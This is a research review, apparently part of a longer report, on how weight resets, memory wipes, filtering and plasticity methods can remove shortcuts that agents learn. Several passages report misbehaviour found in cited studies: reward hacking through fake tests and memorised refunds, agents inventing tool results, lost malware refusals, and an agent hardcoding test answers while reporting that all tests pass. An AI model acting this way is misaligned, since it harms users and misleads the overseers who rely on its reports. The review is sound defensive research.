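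Researchers could test resets by taking a model that has just learned to cheat and training copies of it for the same number of further steps. One copy would continue without a reset. The others would start with their weights moved back towards earlier values, with a new reference model and a restarted optimiser, or from a checkpoint saved before the cheating began. Each version would train once with the loophole open and once with it closed. They would measure cheating and correct solutions before the reset, immediately after it and throughout relearning.

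If the loophole stayed open, a model reset to its original weights would probably find it again, since the original model found it within about 100 steps. Switching to a new reference model would leave the cheating in place and reduce the pressure against it.

If the loophole is closed so that the evaluator ignores any function the model supplies, a correct solution earns the same reward with or without a fake test function. Training then puts little pressure on the model to stop writing fake tests. Brown and Young's agents kept old preferences for much the same reason. Moving the weights back could remove the habit, and retraining would not favor its return. If the copy without a reset kept writing fake tests and the reset copy did not, the difference would show what forgetting contributed beyond closing the loophole.

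## Clearing the memory of language-model agents

A language-model agent can pick up a shortcut without any change to its weights, in which case resetting the weights would not remove it. Many agents store a record of each task they finish and look up similar records when a new task arrives. If an agent used a shortcut to complete an earlier task, it can reuse that shortcut when it looks up the record. Unlike weights, these records are usually text that a designer can read, edit or delete. But it is difficult to know which ones to delete and whether the agent will write them again.

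### How a stored episode becomes a habit

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, describe the usual cycle. The memory holds pairs (q, e), where q is a task and e is what the agent did. When a new task arrives:

1. The program finds the K stored tasks that are most similar to it.
2. It places those records in the model's working context as examples.
3. The model attempts the new task.
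4. The program may add the new task and the attempt to the memory.

The researchers found that the more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this experience-following. This is why memory helps, but it also lets errors spread, because an agent can copy a wrong answer, store the copy and retrieve it later.

### Memory-driven reward hacking

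Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how accumulated memory affects an agent's behaviour. One experiment ran the model Qwen3-Coder-480B in SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its past attempts. The agent spent three rounds on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. The researchers then gave the model 160 requests to write malware, with and without the strategies in its context.

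| | Without memory | With memory | With memory and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused to write malware | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Attack success rate | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Software bugs fixed | 46% | 60% | 60% |

The warning was that the memories were only for reference and that the agent must decide independently. Adding it restored about a quarter of the lost refusals without making the agent worse at fixing bugs.

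Losing refusals is not a shortcut in this report's sense, since nothing rewarded the agent for writing malware. The comparison also changes more than the memory. The model's instructions were a single sentence in the version without memory, and adding memory brought in a long list of strategies and encouragement to use them. A control with equally long but irrelevant text would show how much the strategies themselves mattered.

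The other experiment tests behavior closer to a shortcut. Shao and colleagues use "deployment-time reward hacking" to mean an agent repeating whatever scored well in its memory, even when this harms the user or the business. They wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent three successful and three failed episodes in the format of AgentNet, a system of agents with shared methods for storing and retrieving experience. In one customer-service case, the memory listed a 99.5% success rate for refunds and 2% for explaining company policy. A customer then asked what the exchange policy was, and the agent refunded their most recent order.

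The table shows how many responses a language-model judge labelled unsafe in one of three runs, with ten cases per field. Human judges disagreed with the language-model judge's labels on at most two of the 40 cases for any model.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
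| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |

Without memory, no model gave an unsafe response. A warning to treat the memory with caution only reduced the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

The researchers designed these cases to tempt the agent. They wrote the records themselves, and in the customer-service case the instructions also defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The results show that models will follow such a memory, but not how often one would develop in practice. In a second version, the agent built up its memory from nothing. Qwen2.5-72B played a customer-service agent for 100 rounds with simulated customers, and the researchers tested it on ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much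 worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating, and it then began to associate refunds with high ratings. A single episode seems to have been enough to cause the decline, though this is one model in one scenario.

### Keeping, filtering and deleting records

A designer can keep every record in an agent's memory, filter records before storing them, delete some later, or wipe the memory. Xiong and colleagues compared the first three policies on three agents, all running mainly on GPT-4o-mini. One agent writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on networked devices. Each started with 100 to 180 records in memory.

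The strict filter stored an attempt only if it matched the known correct answer closely enough. The coarse filter used a language model to judge each attempt. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| Policy | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting records only | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Store everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Coarse filter | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
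| Coarse filter, delete by results | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Strict filter | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Strict filter, delete by results | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

Storing everything was worse than adding nothing, clearly so for two of the agents. The agents that added nothing still had their starting records, so their memory had not been wiped. Xiong and colleagues report that filtering and deleting together gave an average gain of 10 percentage points over storing everything. By the figures in the table, the strict filter alone gained about 16 points over storing everything and 12 over keeping only the starting records.

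Deleting by results removes a record if the agent has retrieved it more than n times and the average score of the tasks that used it is at or below a threshold β. This improved all three agents with the strict evaluator. With the coarse evaluator, it reduced the network agent's accuracy by more than 7 points, because the same unreliable evaluator was used to choose both which records to store and which to delete.

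Another rule deletes records that the agent has rarely retrieved recently. Combined with the strict filter, it reduced the health-records memory from 1,012 records to 302 with almost no change in accuracy. This saves space but defends poorly against shortcuts, because a shortcut that the agent uses often will survive. *FSFM* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a related approach in which a record's retention falls as e^(−λt), where t is the time since the record was last reinforced. Its tests on data from a China Mobile customer assistant measured efficiency, the quality of the stored content and the removal of security risks, but not reliance on shortcuts.

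The strict filter has access to the correct answers, which few working agents have. In the refund example, filtering by customer ratings would keep the refunds and discard the policy explanations.

### Inflated grades

When no correct answer is available, an agent often has to grade its own work. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, measured how often this puts mistakes into memory with a good grade. Let r be the stored grade and U the true result, each 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Their main measure is

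leniency = P(r = 1 | U = 0),

the share of wrong answers that the model marks as correct. On factual questions, it was 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 41% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers caution against ranking the models by these figures because they did not establish the correct answers in the same way for each.

A stronger judge may not solve the problem, because it may make the same mistakes. Asadolahi and colleagues had several judges regrade 300 answers from Claude Haiku, then lowered the grades of any answers they considered wrong. Before any correction, the stored grades had a correlation of only 0.22 with the truth.

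| Source of the second grade | Correlation of its errors with the original inflation | Correlation with the truth | Change in the memory's correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | +0.10 |
| Average of the three | 0.33 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| Check against retrieved evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | +0.59 |

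Combining the judges did not help much because they shared many errors. The check against outside evidence worked far better because its errors were mostly unrelated to the original grader's.

The researchers' correction, LUCID, applies the same idea without looking up any answers. They tested it on the 1,534 questions in the development set of BIRD, a benchmark in which an agent answers questions by writing database queries. For each question, the agent retrieved four similar past episodes and used its own grades to decide which to trust. LUCID lowered an episode's grade from 1 to 0 if its query failed or gave inconsistent results, if it returned nothing when the question expected an answer, or if it searched for a name or value that did not appear in the question. The last check is meant to catch details copied from an earlier task. LUCID left the episodes in memory.

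Across two runs, the agent correctly answered an average of 52.4% of the questions without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory and 56.9% with LUCID. Correcting the grades therefore helped more than adding self-graded memory. LUCID beat self-graded memory by 1.9 percentage points in one run and 3.9 in the other, and both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero.

A correction can miss many bad records and still help if enough of those it flags are really wrong. If lowering a wrong record's grade gains g on average, and lowering a good one's loses h, the share of flagged records that are wrong must exceed

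h / (g + h).

The share of flagged episodes that must be wrong for corrections to break even is 50% if a mistaken correction does as much harm as a proper one does good, and 80% if it does four times as much. On BIRD, 90% of the flagged episodes were wrong. But LUCID checks for signs of failure, and a shortcut may leave none. For example, an unnecessary refund goes through without an error and pleases the customer.

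### Outdated constraints

A record can also be accurate when the agent stores it and become misleading later. Nakayashiki (2026) tested this with a business scenario in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*. An agent inherited six one-line notes, each linked to a source record, and could check two of the sources before making a decision. One note said that a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and must not be used again. In one version, a newer record had withdrawn the prohibition, but the note had not changed. A competitor then cut its prices, which made the discount tempting.

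Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, ran the scenario 25 times each. They followed the outdated note in 77.3% of the 150 runs. The rate was 74.7% in a repeat with new wording and also in a second scenario about choosing a supplier. The models did change their minds when they checked the right source. In the first 150 runs, all 32 decisions made after checking it agreed with the newer record, compared with 2 of the 118 made without checking it.

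Nakayashiki then replaced one of the two sources the agent had chosen with the relevant one. Decisions that agreed with the newer record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. This is not a practical remedy, because someone has to know which note is outdated. A more practical remedy was a single sentence telling the agent to check notes that limit one of the options it is considering. In a memory with three such notes, one of them outdated, this sentence raised the number of decisions that agreed with the newer record from 16 to 150 out of 150. Showing the date of the latest source record had no clear benefit.

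Deleting the constraint would have avoided these mistakes, but it causes others when the constraint is still valid. When Nakayashiki deleted the still-valid prohibition from the note, the models violated it in 32 of 150 runs, and in 35 of 150 in the repeat. The memories were small and artificial, and one author ran all the experiments. The results do not show how often constraints become outdated in real use.

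A system can keep a mistake in memory beside its correction instead of deleting it. In *OpenKAGE* (2026), a system in which groups of agents share knowledge, each corrected belief stays in memory with a record of what the agent believed, what is true and how it discovered the difference. This could stop an agent from adopting the same false belief again, provided it retrieves the correction along with the mistake.

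### Instruction files that only grow

Many programmers give coding agents standing instructions in a file such as CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads when it starts work. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 individual instructions in 1,867 software repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime. People rarely deleted instructions one at a time. Rewrites that removed at least three quarters of a file accounted for 67.2% of the deleted instructions.

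Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why they added an instruction and then hesitate to remove it. Testing the instructions one at a time isn't enough, because two may do the same job, and the harm appears only when both are removed. In the worst case, a file with n instructions has 2ⁿ combinations to test, or about 550 billion for the median file, which has 39 instructions.

The deletion records fit this explanation. The chance that someone deletes an instruction halves about every 3.1 commits (saved changes to the repository). Because the chance shrinks so quickly, the fitted model implies that 74.5% of instructions would stay forever without a wholesale rewrite. The file therefore keeps growing even if the work does not change.

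The proposed remedy is to put a comment beside each instruction recording why it was added. Only the model that maintains the file can read the comments, not the one that does the work. After 51 rounds of an artificial test with hidden requirements, files without comments were 211.3% larger than necessary, while files with comments were 1.4% larger. Both kinds of file met the same share of the requirements, 44%. In a small test on real repositories, removing instructions with the help of comments improved instruction-following by 17.7%.

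This study measured file size and instruction-following, not shortcuts. It is relevant because an old workaround can remain in such a file long after the problem it solved has gone. If the file doesn't record why the workaround was added, whoever maintains it cannot easily tell the workaround from a rule that still matters.

### What a full wipe leaves in place

Wiping the memory removes bad records without anyone having to identify them. In the tests of deployment-time reward hacking, models without memory gave no unsafe responses. But a wipe can only return an agent to its model's behaviour without memory, which may already be bad. Shao and colleagues gave agents 30 tasks that required a tool and made the tool fail. Without memory, GPT-4.1 invented a result in 60% of cases and Qwen3-Coder-480B in 63.3%. A memory of about 1,300 earlier plans raised both figures by 10 percentage points, or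 three more cases for each model. Wiping that memory would remove only the increase. Shortcuts in the weights need a different remedy, such as further training or a reset of the model.

Nor does a wipe change the environment. If customers still give high ratings for refunds, an agent with an empty memory can learn to issue them again. Asadolahi and colleagues' model of a self-graded memory shows how quickly this kind of problem could return. Let p be the share of trusted records that are wrong. The agent's error rate is

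e = e₀ + κp,

where e₀ is its error rate with a clean memory and κ is how much wrong records mislead it. If the grader accepts a share ℓ of wrong answers and s of correct ones, the share of wrong records in the next round is

p′ = eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s).

On BIRD, the researchers measured e₀ = 0.32, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.76 and s = 0.90. With these values, the share of wrong records in the model settles at 45%, close to the 42% they observed. The same formula can also compare the effect of wiping the memory with that of improving the grading.

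| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe, same grader | 0% | 28% | 39% | 43% | 45% |
| Wipe, grader half as lenient | 0% | 17% | 21% | 22% | 22% |
| No wipe, grader half as lenient | 45% | 29% | 24% | 23% | 22% |

A wipe on its own postpones the problem by a few rounds. Halving the leniency roughly halves the share of wrong records in the long run, with or without a wipe. In the model, new records replace the old ones each round. If the memory never deleted anything, old mistakes would fade more slowly and a wipe would be more useful.

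Instruction files also start growing again after they are cut. In 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through their first wholesale rewrite, the median number of instructions fell by 73.1% and then began to rise. The growth rate increased from 2.8% to 4.8% per commit, but the higher rate applied to a much smaller file. Ten commits after the rewrite, the median file was still 60.7% below its old size.

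Wiping the memory also discards useful experience. SE-Agent would presumably fall from fixing 60% of its test bugs back to 46%. Deleting records selectively is worth the extra effort if it keeps most of that gain. This depends on a reliable way to tell good records from bad ones.

### Working with fresh contexts

A milder form of forgetting is to start each session with an empty working context and give the agent only selected notes. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent whose context resets between sessions but whose folder of text files remains. After a reset, the agent sees all of its general knowledge file but only a one-line summary of each past episode. OpenKAGE compresses each day's events into a store of concepts. Of the text about the day's progress, only a one-sentence summary reaches the next day unchanged.

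This arrangement can remove a failed line of reasoning that the agent would otherwise keep building on, but it can also remove something the agent needs. Even without a reset, agents lose track of earlier instructions during long tasks. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the examples of a web agent that stops applying a condition such as "new only" and a computer-use agent that loses an earlier safeguard and takes an irreversible action. A fresh context can help if it restates the original task and its constraints in full, but an agent that restarts from a summary without them is certain to lose them.

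These accounts describe designs and failures without comparing fresh and continuous contexts, so they do not show that starting afresh reduces reliance on shortcuts. The effect of a reset would depend heavily on who writes the notes. Suppose a coding agent makes a failing test pass by writing the expected answer directly into the program, then leaves a note that says "all tests pass". The next session starts with an empty context, but the shortcut is still in the code and the note gives no reason to look for it. The new session would be more likely to find the shortcut if it received the original task and had to run new tests before reading the note.

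## What resets cost in performance, computation and skill

Wiping an agent's notes deletes some useful experience. Resetting a network can make an agent incompetent for a while, and some of the lost skill may never return. It also discards training that somebody has paid for.

### The drop after a reset

Periodic resets raised the scores of many agents with a replay buffer, but performance fell sharply after each reset and usually took a few thousand steps to recover. Suppose a designer resets an agent every 200,000 steps and it needs 5,000 steps to recover. The impaired share of each interval is

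5,000 / 200,000 = 2.5%.

If the reward climbs steadily from zero back to its usual level, the agent loses only half of that, or 1.25% of its reward. In a simulator this loss matters little, because a fall wastes only computing time.

Outside a simulator, the average can hide a serious danger. Suppose a robot falls once every 10,000 steps when trained and once every 100 steps when newly reset. Over a 200,000-step interval, it would fall 19.5 times in its 195,000 normal steps and 50 times in its 5,000 impaired ones. The impaired 2.5% of steps would account for 72% of the falls, and the total would be about three and a half times what it would be without the reset.

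*AltNet* avoids the drop by keeping a reset network away from the controls until it has trained again:

1. Two networks share a replay buffer. The active network acts and learns. The passive one only learns, from the active network's experience and the buffer.
2. After a fixed interval, the active network gets new random weights and becomes passive.
3. The other network, which has been training all along, takes over.
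4. The cycle repeats.

The interval in environment steps is U / (R · N), where U is 200,000 updates, R is the replay ratio and N is the number of networks. With one update per step, the two networks swap roles every 100,000 steps, so a reset network gets 100,000 updates before it acts.

The researchers tested this on four simulated running and hopping tasks, with a million steps per run and ten runs per task. They compared it with SAC, ordinary periodic resets and an earlier method called RDE, which also resets several networks in turn. RDE chooses among the networks' proposed actions by a weighted vote, so a newly reset network can still act. The table shows the average return over the whole run, including any drops.

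| Method | One update per step | Four updates per step |
|---|---|---|
| SAC without resets | 430 | 409 |
| SAC with ordinary resets | 467 | 565 |
| RDE | 510 | 585 |
| AltNet | 543 | 617 |

AltNet's learning curves did not drop after resets, whereas RDE's dropped sharply at one update per step. AltNet's advantage over RDE came mostly from two of the four tasks. The methods were almost level on the third, and RDE was slightly ahead on the fourth at four updates per step.

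When the researchers shrank the two networks until they had as many weights combined as a single SAC network, performance was nearly the same, so the extra network did not help merely by adding capacity. Performance declined when they stopped the resets after 400,000 steps.

AltNet also worked with PPO, which has no replay buffer. On a four-legged running task lasting 10 million steps, it earned nearly twice as much reward as ordinary PPO, while the performance of PPO with ordinary resets collapsed after each reset. AltNet's reset network could recover because it learned from the other network's current experience.

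That arrangement has a drawback if the active network relies on a shortcut, because the passive network learns from experience shaped by that shortcut. AltNet also swaps the networks on a fixed schedule, whether or not the passive one is ready. A designer could use the waiting period to test the passive network on cases where the shortcut fails, and delay the swap if it does badly. The experiments did not include such a test.

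### Computation and tuning

If an agent trains for a million steps, with one update per step and a reset every 200,000 steps, its final network has received only 200,000 of the million updates. The other 800,000 updates went to networks that were discarded, although those networks collected useful data.

As with the image classifiers, the fair comparison is ordinary training with the same number of environment steps and updates, because extra practice alone can raise an agent's score.

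On the hopping task, AltNet with four updates per step had a return of 386 after 500,000 steps, 51% higher than the 255 for SAC with four updates. But AltNet trains two networks. If each network gets four updates per step, SAC needs eight to match AltNet's computation. SAC with eight updates reached 294, which reduces AltNet's advantage to 31%.

Resets also need tuning. In *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2023) studied agents that control simulated bodies from images, and found that the effect of resets "strongly depends" on the interval between them. On a four-legged running task, ten resets led to poor performance, so the researchers used five. Someone who tried only ten might have concluded that resets do not work on that task.

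The benefit depended on the rest of the training procedure too. Resets helped markedly when the agents trained on unaltered images, but added little and sometimes did harm when the agents trained on slightly altered copies, a standard technique called data augmentation. Data augmentation alone also beat resets alone, so an experiment that leaves it out can make resets look more useful than they are.

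A larger search gave a less favourable result. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained agents on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames each. They tried resetting the last one or two layers, once or three times, and tested 18 settings of Shrink & Perturb that varied the shrink factor λ and the amount of noise.

The best reset setting was the mildest, which reset one layer once. The best Shrink & Perturb setting used the least noise and did not shrink the weights at all (λ = 1). Every other setting did worse, and even the best ones did not differ significantly from ordinary training. Testing all 22 settings three times on every game would take 3,762 training runs. A comparison that tunes resets this extensively should tune ordinary training to a similar extent.

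### Skill that the remaining data cannot restore

Resets had clearly helped on the shorter Atari 100k benchmark, and the difference may be due to how much data the buffer held. In Atari 100k, the buffer keeps everything the agent has experienced. In the longer runs, it held only 4 million frames, 8% of the 50 million the agent had seen by the first reset. Nikishin and colleagues suspect that this was too little for a quick recovery.

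After a reset, an agent relearns some skills more slowly than others, even with a full buffer. Suppose the buffer holds a million transitions, of which ten show a rare emergency, and each update draws 256 transitions at random. In 5,000 updates, the agent draws about 13 examples of the emergency among 1.28 million transitions. Its average score may have recovered by then, but it has had very little practice at the emergency. If resets come every 200,000 updates, it will have drawn about 512 examples by the next one, which erases what it learned from them.

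Retraining cannot restore a skill once the earlier training data are gone, unless the agent meets the same situations again. This happens in continual learning, where a network learns one task after another and usually discards the earlier data. Even without resets, the network loses old skills because training on new tasks overwrites weights used for earlier tasks. This loss is called catastrophic forgetting.

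Continual backpropagation, introduced by Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues in 2021, tries to limit the damage by replacing only the units (neurons) that seem to contribute least. For each unit it keeps a running score,

u ← ηu + (1 − η) · |h| · Σₖ|wₖ|,

where h is the unit's output, the wₖ are its outgoing weights and η, for example 0.99, determines how slowly the score changes. At a low, steady rate, the method gives the lowest-scoring units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. New units are exempt for a while, because their scores start low.

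The method preserves a network's ability to learn but is not designed to preserve old skills. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) contrasts it with replay, which counters forgetting by continuing to train on earlier situations.

The bachelor's thesis *Evaluating Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks Trained with Continual Backpropagation* (Jučas, 2025) measured how much a network trained with this method forgets. The network, which had three hidden layers of 400 units, learned to recognise handwritten digits with shuffled pixels. Each task applied a different fixed pixel shuffle to 10,000 images. The network learned 100 tasks, then another 2,400, and every hundredth of these repeated the first task.

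Networks trained with continual backpropagation forgot more than those trained with any of the four alternatives: ordinary training, a penalty on large weights, the Adam optimiser and Shrink & Perturb. Even after the first task had returned 25 times, the network was no better at remembering it. Networks trained with ordinary training or Adam forgot less but lost more of their ability to learn new tasks.

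At a replacement rate of 0.001% of units per image, a layer of 400 units has about 40 replacements per task. A lower rate reduced forgetting. Lowering η, which affects only the choice of units, also reduced it, which suggests that the method was replacing units that old tasks still needed. Jučas attributes the improvement from a lower η to older scores counting for more, but in the formula above a lower η makes them count for less.

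A gentler version reset each weight of a selected unit with probability one half. With this version, the network kept its full ability to learn and forgot slightly less about tasks it had seen only once. These results come from one simple kind of network and one artificial set of tasks, so they may not carry over to larger systems or to agents.

The score could also lead continual backpropagation to reset units that detect counterexamples to a shortcut while keeping units that detect the shortcut itself. In Waterbirds, only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. Suppose one unit in a bird classifier responds only to those 56 images, and another responds just as strongly to every image. If their outgoing weights are the same size, the second unit's average score is about 86 times as high. A unit that detects a common misleading background would also score well. Jučas's tasks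 contained no known shortcut, so this risk is an inference from the formula.

### What gentler designs preserve

Several methods try to restore plasticity while erasing less. They differ in what survives at the moment of the change.

| Method | Update | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink & Perturb | θ ← λθ + noise | A weaker copy of every weight |
| Plasticity injection | Output becomes h_old + h_new − h_copy | All of the network's outputs |
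| Continual backpropagation | Full reset of the least useful units | All other units |
| Calibrated partial resets | Small pull towards random weights, strongest for less useful units | Most of every unit |
| Fisher-guided forgetting | Changes to weights, guided by how sensitive the outputs are to them | The weights that matter most to current outputs |

**Shrink & Perturb** shrinks all weights by the same factor, λ, so repeated use can erase a great deal. With λ = 0.4, three applications without training in between leave 6.4% (0.4³) of each original weight. How much the method helps depends on the learning algorithm. *Forager* (2026), which tests agents in a world with changing tasks, reports that it largely prevented the loss of plasticity in PPO but did not significantly help DQN, which uses a replay buffer. Resetting dormant neurons with ReDo did help DQN.

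**Plasticity injection** leaves the network's outputs unchanged at first, so it causes no immediate drop in performance. In the 57 Atari games, Nikishin and colleagues applied it to the last two of five layers, while the first three kept learning. One injection after 50 million frames gave an aggregate score about 20% higher than the alternatives, including resets and Shrink & Perturb. Across several injection times, performance improved consistently in 12 games and slightly in 18, hardly changed in 24 and got worse in 3.

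The method needs more memory and training time than the original network, but it saved about 20 hours on one graphics processor compared with using a larger network from the start, with similar results. Triggering the injection when the size of the weights reached three times its initial value worked as well as triggering it at a fixed time, so a designer may not need to search for the right moment.

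Preserving every output also preserves every shortcut. In the bird classifier example, the old last layer would still add 2.94 to the "waterbird" score whenever the background contained water. To cancel this, the new part would have to learn to subtract 2.94, and training on the original data would not teach it to do this.

**Calibrated partial resets** combine selection with small changes. The method scores each unit by how strongly training is currently adjusting its incoming weights, and scales the scores so that the average in each layer is 1. A unit with score u then moves towards random weights by the fraction

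r = ρ · min(2 / (1 + e^(κ(u − 1))), 1),

and its outgoing weights shrink by the same fraction. With the usual values, ρ = 0.015 and κ = 16, a unit at or below the average moves by 1.5%. One with a score of 1.1 moves by 0.5%, and one with a score of 1.5 hardly moves.

*Calibrated Partial Resets* compares the method with several others on agents whose tasks change. The table shows final returns on a sequence of robot-arm tasks and a sequence of simplified Atari games, with five runs of each.

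| Method | Robot-arm tasks | Simplified Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.145 | 1.9 |
| Shrink & Perturb | 0.150 | 3.3 |
| Continual backpropagation | 0.100 | 5.8 |
| ReDo | 0.137 | 11.5 |
| Calibrated partial resets | 0.200 | 52.3 |

The game results varied widely between runs. On the robot-arm tasks, the figure for ordinary training comes from using the same optimiser as the reset methods. Ordinary training with a different optimiser, Adam, finished at 0.167, ahead of every method except calibrated partial resets.

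A longer test used a four-legged robot on ground whose friction changed every 20 million steps. Over 400 million steps, calibrated partial resets were the only method with no lasting collapse in any of 15 runs. A collapse counted as lasting if the return fell by at least 8,000 and stayed down for at least 4 million steps. With a threshold of 10,000, ReDo and another selective method had no collapses either. Collecting more experience before each round of updates also delayed collapse in ordinary training without resets.

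The method added about 6% to training time on the largest task, and it did not reduce performance on single tasks that stayed the same. The experiments measured how well agents adapted, not how much they remembered of tasks whose data were gone.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that the gentleness of a reset may matter less than choosing the right neurons at the right time. *PRIME* combined its own detector with ReSiN's milder change to neurons. When applied equally often, this combination performed about as well as a hard reset.

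**Fisher-guided forgetting** uses the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's output probabilities are to each weight:

Fᵢ = E[(∂ log p / ∂θᵢ)²].

Methods of this kind commonly add noise to the weights, θᵢ ← θᵢ + sᵢεᵢ, where εᵢ is random and the scale sᵢ is smaller for weights with a large Fᵢ. The noise is meant to reduce the influence of early experience without disrupting what the network needs now.

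The master's thesis *The Primacy Bias Through the Lens of the Fisher Information Matrix* (Falzari, 2024) tested the approach on simulated control tasks. The approach generally beat both soft actor-critic (SAC) and SAC with periodic resets, especially on complex tasks, but added 15 to 20% to training time. Changing only the critic often worked better than changing the whole agent. Simple random noise, which ignores the Fisher information, also improved on SAC, so some of the benefit does not depend on careful selection.

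Fisher-guided forgetting protects the weights an agent's outputs are most sensitive to, which gives it the same weakness as the score in continual backpropagation. If an agent relies on a shortcut, its outputs are probably sensitive to the weights behind that shortcut. The method would then disturb those weights least, unless the agent had first met situations where the shortcut failed and had begun to rely on something else.
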